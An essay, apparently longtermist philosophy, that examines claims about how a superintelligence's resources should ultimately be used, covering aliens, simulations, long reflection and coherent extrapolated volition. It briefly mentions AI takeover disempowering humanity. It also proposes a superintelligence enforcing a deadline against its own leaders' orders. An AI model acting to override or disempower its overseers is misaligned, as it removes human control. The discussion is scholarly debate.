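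Suppose we can conclude from our evidence only that the treaty has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of improving the distant future, and that it would otherwise do equal harm. If the stakes are 10²¹ units, its expected value is between −2 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²⁰. If we insisted on an exact probability, say 50.0001 per cent, we would have an overwhelming reason to sign. If we accept only the range, we cannot tell whether signing is better, and a near-term benefit of a few units is far too small to settle the question. Larger stakes make this problem worse, because they widen the range of possible expected values.

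Evidence about forecasting gives the sceptics some support. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts' political predictions were little better than chance when they looked more than about five years ahead. Tarsney notes that these predictions were still significantly above chance. He adds that nobody seems to have a collection of forecasts covering more than a century that we could use to judge our accuracy over longer periods.

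Lock-in would make part of the forecasting easier. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always comes to rest. If an AGI is about to enforce a constitution for a billion years, we need to predict which constitution it will enforce and judge whether that constitution is good, but we don't need to predict a billion years of politics.

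We might still be unable to judge which choices would make the distant future better, since the mechanisms of lock-in would preserve good and bad values equally well. MacAskill's best example of a change we can predict would be for the worse is global dictatorship. He argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator would never have to defend their moral views in open debate. He also points out that anyone who wants to prevent an AI takeover already makes a judgement of this kind. An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so their objection must be that its civilisation would be worse than ours. He sees no strong reason why we could make that judgement but couldn't compare a world led by the United States with one led by China.

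A complete sceptic could reply that we can't make either judgement, but few people would be indifferent between a free society and a sadist's permanent rule. Cluelessness is most plausible when both arrangements have serious arguments for them, and many real decisions about superintelligence will be like that.

### Leaving the decision until later

If we can't tell which final use is best, it seems sensible not to choose one yet. Stein-Perlman says that people needn't make a final decision immediately after creating superintelligence, and that they first need to work out how to decide. On a linear view, waiting would lose little value, since so few galaxies move out of reach each year.

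Suppose we have two irreversible options, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, and we have no idea which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 0.5. If people would choose correctly 90 per cent of the time after studying the question for longer, waiting has an expected value of 0.9, as long as they still have the choice. If losing the choice would mean getting nothing, waiting is better only when the chance of keeping it is above about 56 per cent.

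Keeping the choice open would take considerable control over the world. Someone would have to stop competitors from claiming the stars, prevent anyone from seizing power, and make sure leaders gave up control when they had promised to. A government strong enough to do this for thousands of years could also lock in its own values, and its leaders might persuade themselves that they should. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in good values can look reckless if a fascist regime might later take over.

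The rules for waiting can also do permanent damage. In one of the possible failures Stein-Perlman lists, a controller adopts a constitution to prevent lock-in but designs it so badly that it rules out great futures. And if the allocation of star systems is hard to reverse, a temporary rule for sharing them could decide most of what happens later.

Postponing the choice therefore still requires prediction. Someone who favours it has to believe that the choice will probably still be open after the wait, and that later people will be wiser or at least no worse. Those beliefs might be wrong, but they concern how institutions would behave during the wait, and people can form them without first knowing the best use of a galaxy.

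## Rival users of the matter, and value that does not come from it

Postponing a decision about distant matter loses us little only if the matter is still available when we decide. Other civilisations might take it first, but if they used it well, part of the value that Stein-Perlman thinks we could lose would exist anyway.

### How much others might take

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. Life on Earth probably had to get through several very unlikely steps before anything like people could evolve. If there are *n* such steps, the chance that a planet completes them all grows with the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, the paper's middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce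 a civilisation. About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so nearly all civilisations should appear long after ours.

Their explanation is that most of those late civilisations never get the chance to evolve. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and loses them only to another grabby civilisation. Once grabby civilisations have filled the universe, there are no empty regions left for a new one to evolve in. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared early.

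The model has only three parameters. Hanson and his co-authors estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They estimate the rate at which grabby civilisations appear from our own date, which they treat as a typical date for one to start. They infer the speed of expansion from the absence of visible grabby civilisations in our sky. Slow ones would appear as large patches, but fast ones arrive soon after their first light, so few observers see them beforehand.

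"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" concludes that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's density of galaxies, light leaving Earth now could reach about 38 billion of them, so our share would be between 0.0003 and 0.08 per cent of those.

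This doesn't make Earthly Utopia a great use of superintelligence. The optimum is what wise people could achieve, so it shrinks along with our share. But even 100,000 of their average galaxies contain 10¹³ stars, so the Solar System remains a negligible part of what we could use.

The empty sky may be weaker evidence against rival civilisations than it looks. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that it counts against civilisations that harvest the energy of whole galaxies, but doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility. If grabby civilisations expand more slowly and change their regions only subtly, astronomers should be able to find their borders as long circular arcs in the sky.

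### What our own existence tells us

Estimates of our share depend heavily on what we infer from the fact that we exist. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, considers three possible rates, one civilisation per 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ stars. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so at the highest rate it would contain a trillion civilisations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. Both lower rates fit what we see. But in a large enough universe, one civilisation per 10²⁰ stars implies ten billion times as many exact copies of us as one per 10³⁰.

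Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers like us that it implies, so we should be almost certain of the hypothesis that makes civilisations more common. People who reject this assumption can still conclude that we should act as if that hypothesis were true. If all our exact copies choose as we do, and we count what they all achieve, our choice matters ten billion times as much under that hypothesis.

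Finnveden then simulates how civilisations spread, assuming that probes travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. About 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets could have sent probes here by now, and apparently none did. His median estimate is that 3.9 planets in 10¹⁷ produce a civilisation that spreads between galaxies, so we should have expected 0.7 arrivals so far. On average, we would get 5 per cent of the reachable universe, and others would eventually have taken 64 per cent of that share if we had left it alone. The 64 per cent figure ranges from 49 to 81 per cent when he varies his assumptions about speed and planets.

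In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook compares several ways of reasoning. Under the self-indication assumption, he is almost certain that there are many grabby civilisations in the region we could affect. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random pick from the observers who actually exist, he is about 85 per cent confident that there are none, though this conclusion reverses if planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

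Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* takes the figure in its title from one of Cook's graphs and uses Finnveden's 64 per cent as a conservative alternative. Both figures count the choices of our exact copies. If we count only what our own choice causes, Riché puts the share below 50 per cent on Cook's model and probably below 1 per cent on Finnveden's. The choice of decision theory therefore affects the share more than any of the astronomical assumptions that Finnveden varies.

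Substitutes could also come from Earth, not only from aliens. Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve here and settle the same galaxies after a fairly short delay by cosmic standards.

### What our use adds

Suppose we would use some matter with value *v*. If we left it alone, others would take a fraction *q* of it and use that with value *a* for the same amount of matter. On a linear view, Finnveden calculates that our use adds

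*v* − *q* × *a*

If others would take 80 per cent of the matter and use it half as well as we would, then with *v* set at 1 we add 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The other 40 per cent of the value would have existed anyway. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Share others would take | They create nothing of value | Half as well as us | As well as us | As much harm as we do good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
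| 1% | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 64% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 84% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 1.84 |

This makes Earthly Utopia look better to someone who cares about the total value and not about who creates it. In the worked case, a ban that binds only humanity leaves a total of 0.4 instead of 10⁻²¹. That is a large loss, but smaller than the near-total loss Stein-Perlman describes. If others would take at least 90 per cent of the matter and use it as well as we could, Earthly Utopia would count as near-best.

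Settling space can also do harm. If others would get 40 per cent of the possible value from the matter and we would get only 30 per cent, taking it from them would lower the total.

Rivals therefore make it less important that we settle space, but they don't reduce the importance of using well whatever we settle. Once we hold some matter, raising the quality of its use from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1, regardless of what anyone else would have done with it. In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché suggests that people concerned with the distant future might put less effort into preventing extinction and more into ensuring that any civilisation we spread is aligned with good values. This suggestion depends on a second hypothesis, that other civilisations would create about as much value as ours.

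We have very little evidence about that hypothesis. Finnveden points out that humans are more likely than aliens to share our values, though the goals of advanced civilisations might converge. Someone who expects both to do more harm than good could still want humans to settle space, provided aliens would be bad enough. With *q* at 0.64, their use would have to be about 1.6 times as bad as ours. (Finnveden gives 1.4, which fits a rounded *q* of 0.7.)

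### Bargains without contact

If others reach most of the universe before us, we might influence how they use it by trading with them. Finnveden imagines a civilisation that experiments on minds without caring whether they suffer. We might trade with it so that it uses some future equivalent of anaesthetic, which would reduce suffering in matter that we never controlled.

Acausal trade would extend such bargains to civilisations we can never meet or signal. Suppose two civilisations can each get 10 units of value by spending everything on their own goals. Each could instead give up 1 unit to make something worth 3 units to the other. If both do so, each ends up with 12. Neither can check what the other does, but each may reason that the other faces the same choice and thinks about it in much the same way. Its own decision to cooperate is then evidence that the other cooperates too.

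People who accept causal decision theory, which ranks options only by their effects, reject this reasoning. We can't cause changes in a region we can't reach, so they would keep the 1 unit. Those who accept the reasoning still have to work out which distant civilisations exist, what they want and whether they would keep their side of the bargain.

Stein-Perlman allows for value from acausal trade but doesn't estimate how much, and the more there is, the weaker his claim becomes. If perfect use of all our matter is worth 1 and trade could add 0.25, then a civilisation that uses its matter perfectly but never trades gets 0.8 of the possible value, short of the 0.9 needed for a near-best future. If trade could add 9, the same civilisation gets a tenth of the possible value.

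Good use of most matter may still be necessary, because a civilisation needs something to offer in trade. If its partners want things that take matter and energy to build, a civilisation confined to the Solar System can offer almost nothing. But they might want something that takes little of either, such as a promise not to create certain kinds of mind. People who had accepted Earthly Utopia could make that promise, and if the return were large enough, their future could be close to optimal even if they never used another star. Partners might even want our galaxies left empty. The future would then still depend on what we did with most of the matter, because the best use of it would be to leave it alone.

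### If the stars are only a backdrop

The distant matter may not exist. Bostrom's simulation argument starts from the idea that advanced civilisations could run huge numbers of detailed simulations of people like us. If they do, most people with experiences like ours are in a simulation, and the stars they see may be little more than images.

Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom puts the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20 per cent. Thomas (2021) argues in *Simulation expectation* that we are much more likely to be simulated than not, but denies that discovering many simulations, or running them ourselves, must raise the odds. A fixed probability of 20 per cent would hardly affect Stein-Perlman's claim, because it would reduce the expected value of distant matter by only a fifth, and that matter outweighs the Solar System by a factor of 10²¹.

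In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) presents a more serious challenge. A larger future would have room for more simulations, which makes it less likely that we are the originals. Suppose the far future contains 10³⁰ times as much conscious experience as Earth will have in the next century or two, and a millionth of it occurs on simulated planets whose inhabitants are about to settle space. There would then be 10²⁴ times as much experience in simulated versions of our situation as in the original. Most simulations are probably short, because a simulator can run many short ones with the computation needed for one long one, so the people in them have no far future to influence. If the future were ten times as large, we would have ten times as much at stake but only a tenth of the chance of being able to affect it.

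Helping people near us does some good whether or not all of us are simulated, as long as the simulation includes them in detail. If all our copies act as we do, it does good many times over. Tomasik compares work aimed at the far future with work aimed at the near term by the ratio

*T* × *D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*)

*T* is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the far future than in the near future, since far-future experience may be more intense and easier to control. *D* is a discount for how hard the far future is to influence, *E*/*N* is the size of the near future relative to the far future, and *F* is the fraction of far-future experience in simulations of our situation. Tomasik's illustrative guesses are 10,000 for *T*, a thousandth for *D* and a millionth for *F*. With *E*/*N* at 10⁻³⁰, the ratio is 10⁷, compared with 10³¹ if there were no simulations.

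On these guesses, the simulation argument cuts the far future's advantage over near-term work from a factor of about 10^31 to about 10^7, so the far future still matters much more. Near-term work would matter more only if the far future were over ten million times harder to influence than Tomasik supposes, which some people who stress our ignorance of long-term effects might accept.

To estimate *F*, Tomasik reasons that even a 0.05 per cent chance that advanced civilisations devote 20 per cent of their experience to simulating ancestors gives an average of one part in 10,000. He then assumes that 1 per cent of those simulations cover a period like ours. Critics can attack this guess because we know nothing about the simulators' motives. Most of the simulated characters people have created so far are in video games and don't resemble anybody's ancestors.

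Uncertainty about *F* can restore much of the far future's importance. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that *F* is a millionth and a 1 per cent chance that it is 10⁻²⁰. The average ratio is then about 10¹⁹, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. This reply doesn't work for people who use the self-indication assumption or count their copies' choices, because they have to give more weight to the possibility with more simulations, where they have more copies. For them, the ratio stays at about ten million.

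### An infinite universe

Cook notes that current observations allow for an infinite universe. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many happy lives and infinitely many miserable ones. Adding 10⁵⁰ happy lives to an infinite number leaves it infinite, and infinite happiness minus infinite suffering has no definite value. Someone who ranks outcomes by their totals then can't say that a great use of superintelligence is better than Earthly Utopia, or that either is better than extinction. They also can't say that saving a drowning child is better than walking past, so the problem affects much more than Stein-Perlman's claim.

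A leading response is to add up the differences between two outcomes instead of comparing their totals. We match each place in one outcome with the same place in the other, subtract one value from the other, and sum the results. Because the expansion of space limits our reach, our actions cause differences only within a finite region. The sum is therefore finite, and a great use beats Earthly Utopia by as much as it would in a finite universe.

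But matching places can conflict with matching people. Imagine an endless row of planets with one person on each, where every tenth person is miserable and the rest are happy. There are infinitely many miserable people, so we could rearrange everyone to put a miserable person on every second planet. If we compare the two outcomes planet by planet, the new arrangement is far worse, although nobody is worse off.

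Counting our copies' choices along with our own causes another difficulty. An infinite universe that is much the same everywhere contains infinitely many exact copies of us, so the differences those choices make no longer stay within a finite region. Finnveden and Tomasik both avoid this by considering only a very large but finite part of the universe. We could instead compare the average value per unit of volume over larger and larger regions, which would rise if all our copies chose well. But an event that happens only once would not change the average over an infinite universe, even if that event were a civilisation filling every galaxy it could reach with flourishing lives.

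## How a use of superintelligence could meet the standard

Postponing the final choice helps only if people later have a good way to make it. Stein-Perlman describes a series of levels at which a controller could pass on the decision and still meet the standard for a great use.

### A chain of decisions

At level 0, the superintelligence does something near-perfect as its final use. The controller might specify exactly what it should do, tell it what to optimise, or tell it how to choose. Stein-Perlman thinks these look much alike in practice, because a sensible controller would ask to see what optimising for something involved before approving it. At level 1, the controller hands the choice to another system, which almost certainly picks a level 0 use and carries it out with little waste. At level 2, the controller hands the choice to a system that will set up a level 1 system, and so on.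 He thinks the number of levels doesn't matter, as long as the chain ends in something great.

Each extra level can still lose value, and the losses multiply. Suppose a government asks a convention to design a deliberative body, the body chooses a plan, and the superintelligence carries it out. If each of the three steps keeps 97 per cent of the value still available, 91 per cent remains at the end, but if each keeps 90 per cent, only 73 per cent remains. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, where a near-best score starts at 0.9, the first result just counts as near-best and the second falls well short.

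This assumes that nobody notices a mistake in time to try again. Suppose instead that each step goes right 90 per cent of the time, fails visibly 8 per cent, and fails unnoticed 2 per cent. If people repeat a step whenever it fails visibly, they get it right 98 per cent of the time, and three such steps keep 94 per cent of the value. That is better than a single step with a 90 per cent chance of success and no second try. A controller may therefore gain more by making failures visible than by shortening the chain.

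However, if even wise, coordinated people would need three steps that each kept 90 per cent of what remained, they would end up with about 73 per cent, and that would be the optimum by Stein-Perlman's benchmark.

### The long reflection

Stein-Perlman thinks two kinds of system look promising, a long reflection and indirect normativity, but doesn't detail either. A long reflection is a long period in which civilisation tries to work out what is ultimately valuable before it makes irreversible choices, such as settling other stars.

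MacAskill made the case for a long reflection in interviews that MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). He argued that Aristotle devoted himself to ethics and still defended slavery, so we are probably making moral mistakes that are as serious. MacAskill would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero and then let perhaps ten billion people debate for 10,000 years. Compared with a future of ten billion years, that is like 40 minutes in a life of 80 years. Beforehand, society would commit itself only to things that seem good on nearly any moral view, such as more empathy and better knowledge of the facts. AI systems could offer arguments, and perhaps new experiences that bear on moral questions, but people would keep the final judgement or hand it over gradually.

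People might never agree on the best use. MacAskill suggests that they could then divide the universe, with some of it going to art and ordinary flourishing and some to pure bliss. He also considers dividing it equally among ten billion people from the start and letting them trade. He expects a pretty good outcome, but worries that many owners would miss the right answer if there is one. On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to the resources used, if a third of the owners found the best use and the rest created almost nothing of value, the future would be worth about a third of what it could be.

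He has since proposed a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, and treats the long reflection as one version of it. A society may not know where it should end up but still know which conditions would help, just as travellers lost in the wilderness know that higher ground will help. The essay's provisional list of such conditions includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments win over time. Because a viatopia is on track by definition, the difficulty is showing that conditions like these would put a society on track.

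One objection is that a long reflection would start too late. According to *Long reflection*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson argue that people can't end existential risk without making the kind of decisions they had meant to leave for the reflection. For example, a government able to suppress every dangerous technology might be very hard to replace.

A related objection is that a reflection would be unnecessary by the time it was possible. steven0461, in *steven0461's shortform feed*, guesses that anyone able to protect humanity's thinking from bad influences without shutting out good ones would understand human values well enough to calculate much of the answer directly. This may overstate what protection requires, since a judge can dismiss a bribed juror without knowing what verdict an honest jury would reach.

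Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects to the amount of control a long reflection would require. Many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, a world government would have to be far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war and pandemics. People who grew up under it might see a static world of debate as the proper one, and if a small group could veto any proposal to end the debate, it might go on forever.

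A defender could allow ordinary social change and forbid only a few steps that cannot be undone, such as launching probes to other galaxies. That would need much less control. But people's values would then keep changing for reasons unrelated to good arguments, and after 10,000 years the people making the final choice might be no wiser than we are.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

With indirect normativity, the controller tells the superintelligence how to find the right aims instead of telling it what they are. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts.

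The proposal extends this idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might block a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so agreement isn't the same as a majority vote.

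Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* means the AI can't predict what someone would want. *Muddle* means the person's wishes conflict, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, so that any failure is visible and safe.

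He doesn't intend the procedure to be the final answer. It would start with the question of what procedure humanity would want, and it could replace itself with something quite different. It therefore belongs at level 1 or above in Stein-Perlman's scheme.

Yudkowsky's first version may be too cautious to be great. It requires more agreement to steer humanity towards a narrow set of futures than to steer it away from one. In his example, our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we couldn't understand. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. The rule protects people from strange mistakes, but it could also block the radical plan that a great future may need. An AI that followed it might prevent every disaster and still leave nearly all of the galaxies unused.

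Yudkowsky noticed a related problem within two days of writing the essay. If every change needed a compromise, people might never agree to replace the programmers' first attempt with something much better. He decided that the rules about agreement might not belong in the starting procedure after all.

Extrapolation may also fail to preserve what people care about. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. If enough learning would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, giving the computer scientist what he wants may do nothing for the hunter-gatherer. Yudkowsky himself says some of the problems he was working on might be "impossible or ill-defined", and he thinks different reasonable starting definitions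 might lead to different final ones. If value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, acting on those different final definitions could produce enormously different amounts of value.

MacAskill has a more practical worry, that it would be reckless to tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, because people would no longer be keeping their options open. Yudkowsky's proposal partly answers this, since the AI searches for anything people would later regret and changes course if it finds something. But people would have to trust the AI's prediction of their regret, whereas in a long reflection they would do the thinking themselves.

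### The price of waiting

A long reflection would delay the use of distant matter, and Hanson cites suggestions that range from centuries to a million years. Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that humanity loses about one part in five billion of its potential each year as galaxies move out of reach. At that rate, humanity would lose about one part in five million during a thousand years of deliberation, and one part in 5,000 during a million years.

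The loss sounds much worse when we count lives. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, with about 10¹³ stars. If each star could power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, then each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans count, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

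Bostrom nevertheless concludes that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of even one billion years is 10 million, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a delay of a thousand years would lose about one millionth of the achievable welfare. This is more than Ord's figure because Bostrom counts the energy that stars waste while nobody is using it.

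The same reasoning makes any danger while waiting extremely important. A faction might seize control of the deliberation, or the arrangement might collapse into war. The table compares Ord's loss with the chance of such a failure at two constant yearly risks, both invented for illustration.

| Length of deliberation | Reachable matter lost | Chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 a year | Chance of failure at 1 in 10 million a year |
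|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 99.995% | 9.5% |

A yearly risk of losing control of one in 100,000 would be remarkably low for any government in history. Even at that rate, the expected loss each year would be 50,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach, and a million years of deliberation would almost certainly end in losing control.

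How long people should deliberate also depends on how quickly they learn. Suppose they start with a 50 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, which halves every century, and a wrong choice is worth nothing. If the only loss from waiting were the receding galaxies in Ord's estimate, they should deliberate for about 2,400 years. With a yearly risk of failure of one in 100,000, they should stop after about 840 years. By then their chance of choosing wrongly would be down to 0.14 per cent, and another year of study would reduce it by less than the yearly risk of failure. So the loss from waiting may well be small enough to justify centuries of thought, but the argument from receding galaxies alone can't justify a million years.

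People who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to hurry, but delaying space settlement doesn't require delaying superintelligence. If a long reflection began after people had built an aligned superintelligence, they could use it to cure diseases and slow ageing straight away. Those now alive would then lose much less by waiting a thousand years to settle distant galaxies than by waiting a thousand years for the medicine.

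Lukas Gloor, in a passage that MichaelA quotes, warns people who are most concerned about suffering not to rely too much on later reflection. Such reflection is most likely if careful and open-minded altruists end up in control, and they will probably avoid most terrible futures anyway. He thinks most of the suffering we should expect comes from futures in which events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control.

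### Failure with alignment solved

Even if the superintelligence does exactly what its controller wants, Stein-Perlman sees many ways its use could fall short. In the simplest, a well-meaning controller mistakenly chooses a badly flawed goal, or a badly flawed method for finding one, and makes it permanent.

A controller might also leave the decision to people who aren't ready to make it. Stein-Perlman's examples include badly chosen experts, the United Nations, a country's legislators and all adults. These groups may seem legitimate, but his main complaint is that they might make a big decision before using AI to examine the proposals or having time to improve their moral views. A referendum held a month after superintelligence arrives could go badly even if the same voters would have chosen well 50 years later.

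Decisions that need wide agreement risk deadlock. If ten states must all approve a plan, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the plan passes only 11 per cent of the time. If seven votes are enough, it passes 88 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity also stops more bad plans, so it isn't a mistake in itself. But it does great damage if nothing can leave the Solar System without a decision, because repeated disagreement then has the same effect as a ban.

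Rules adopted early can cause similar trouble. Stein-Perlman distinguishes an "AI constitution" that binds the controller from one that has only political and psychological force. Even the weaker kind could make a poor plan the default, and a controller who came to dislike the plan might still be unable to abandon it. People will probably write such rules when they are worried about jobs, privacy and military security, and may give little thought to how they would apply to other galaxies.

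If several powers control superintelligence, they can also fail together. They might fight for status or revenge, or be unable to prove their intentions to one another and use up everything they could have gained by competing for resources. A threat meant as a bluff could lead to catastrophe if one side misjudged how the other would respond. Accidents could happen too, like the false alarms that almost set off nuclear retaliation.

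Stein-Perlman is generally more pessimistic about a world with several powers, partly because each can make all the mistakes a single ruler can. But on a linear view, dividing matter among several powers doesn't lower the expected value if each is as likely to succeed as a single ruler. Suppose one ruler has a 50 per cent chance of using everything perfectly and otherwise wastes it. The expected value is 0.5. If two independent powers each control half the matter and have the same chance of success, the expected value is still 0.5. The chance that all the matter is used perfectly falls to 25 per cent, but so does the chance that all of it is wasted. Because greatness depends on expected value, his pessimism has to rest on the harm that rivals might do to one another.

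He thinks a long list of failures can hide their common cause, which is that few people want what is best, so political pressure doesn't push towards it. In the case he finds most natural, a state controls an aligned superintelligence, but its leaders have never heard of a long reflection, don't see the need for one, or can't get it past their opponents. They use the superintelligence very successfully for familiar purposes. Later they optimise the universe for something ordinary, forbid anyone to optimise it on purpose, or settle into a stable way of life in which the question never comes up. Most people would welcome this "pretty good" future, but wiser people would regard it as a disaster.

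### Whether a "pretty good" future would last

MaxRa, who commented that Earthly Utopia was unlikely, doubted that any "pretty good" future was likely or stable. He suspected that a large share of people who think seriously about the long-term future already want to make the most of it, and that this group would grow. As people became richer and learned how much value they could create, institutions would adopt the same goal, and an aligned AI would help them pursue it.

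Stein-Perlman replied that the people who now think about the long term are an unusual group, and that he would be very surprised if a more typical group had the same views. He expected public debate to focus on topics such as privacy and the future of work. When people did discuss space, he thought they would imagine humans flying in spaceships and argue about what those humans should do, instead of asking how best to use the matter there. He also rejected the idea that an aligned AI would take everyone's wishes into account, because he expected it to do what its controller said.

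The disagreement is partly about whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. Forethought calls this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. If it happened, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* sides more with Stein-Perlman and doesn't expect a near-best future by default. Neither commenter nor author offered evidence about how centuries of wealth and superhuman advice would change people's values, and nobody has observed anything similar.

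MaxRa could be wrong about convergence and still be right that a "pretty good" future wouldn't last. If most people don't care about distant galaxies, a small minority who do could offer a bargain in which the majority keeps the Solar System and the minority gets nearly everything else. The majority would lose almost nothing it wanted, so indifference is a fairly weak barrier to a great future, unless someone has already given the galaxies away or made the bargain illegal.

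Fear of losing control is a stronger barrier. MaxRa himself raised this possibility, quoting Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* (2021). Hanson expects that within a few centuries a strong world government may be managing economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values. Independent colonies could escape those rules, and their competition might eventually overwhelm the industries back home. The colonies would also lower the status of the central government's leaders. Distance would make colonies hard to supervise, and one group that escaped and kept expanding could undo every earlier success in controlling them. If each of a thousand colonies independently had a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. A government that valued its rules might decide that it could not safely allow any colonies.

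MaxRa doubted that the desire for control would be strong enough to suppress all ambition to explore. Stein-Perlman, commenting on Hanson, said that a future in which status-seeking people still make decisions on a cosmic scale is probably a failure anyway.

Better surveillance might remove the reason for a ban on expansion. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers using superintelligent surveillance to prevent anarchy among distant settlements. The title refers to Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which enforces contracts and protects people from attack but does little else. If a trustworthy overseer travelled with each probe, a central government could permit expansion without losing all control. But if the rules were bad, the same overseers could enforce them in every galaxy the probes reached.

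Hanson's argument also creates a problem for the long reflection. A government would have to forbid settlement during the reflection, and its leaders would have the same reasons as any other central authority to keep the ban afterwards. Stein-Perlman suggests giving the controller a specific mandate for a long reflection, and strong safeguards against any faction trying to seize the superintelligence. The mandate could include an end date, after which the leaders would lose their power to stop launches. The superintelligence would have to enforce that date even if the leaders ordered it not to.

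## Which conclusions stand when an assumption is dropped

A temporary ban on settling space makes sense only if irreversible choices really should wait, which is one of the conclusions that Stein-Perlman draws. He says that some of his conclusions would hold without his assumptions about value and scale. Five of them matter most in practice:

- *Alignment is not enough.* A superintelligence that does what its controller wants won't produce a great future unless the controller wants the right thing.
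- *Irreversible choices should wait* until people have a good way to make them.
- *A "pretty good" future is an existential catastrophe*, because it permanently loses most of the value that people could have achieved.
- *Present preferences should not decide directly* what people do with distant matter.
- *The chance of success is a product*: the chance of getting aligned AI times the chance of a great use.

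The claim about "pretty good" futures looks the most fragile, because it depends on the size of the universe. The claims about alignment and waiting sound more like ordinary prudence. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Changed assumption | Alignment is not enough | Irreversible choices should wait | "Pretty good" is a catastrophe | Present preferences should not decide | Success is a product |
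|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has a low limit | Stands: a cruel controller can still ruin Earth | Depends on the risk: waiting could lose a good future already within reach | Depends on the limit: fails if it is about one star system or less | Depends on suffering: most people would choose a future that scores well if it hides none | Needs changing: people could succeed without superintelligence |
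| Only existing people count | Stands: a controller could keep long life for a few | Depends on the choice: the stars can wait, but medicine can't | Depends on lifespans: stands if people still die at the usual age | Depends on judgement: the choosers are the people affected, but they can mistake their own good | Needs changing: some people die before success arrives |
| Steep discounting | Stands: a controller can waste the centuries that count | Fails at 1 per cent a year, unless people learn fast | Depends on the rate and on when settlement could start | Depends on how much of the value reaches people now alive | Needs changing: the formula ignores dates |
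| Weak long-run influence | Stands for the period a controller can affect | Fails: no choice stays made | Fails: a ban on settling space would end by itself | Fails: nobody's preferences could settle the distant future | Needs changing: a great use might not last |
| Rival users | Stands: a bad controller could take matter that others would use well | Stands: rivals are probably very far away | Depends on the rivals: fails if they would supply half the value | Stands: rivals don't make our preferences wiser | Needs changing: others may create value when we fail |

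The claim about alignment holds whichever assumption is dropped. The claim about "pretty good" futures never holds without a condition. The claim about waiting holds up less well than expected and fails outright in two rows of the table.

### Cruel controllers and kind ones

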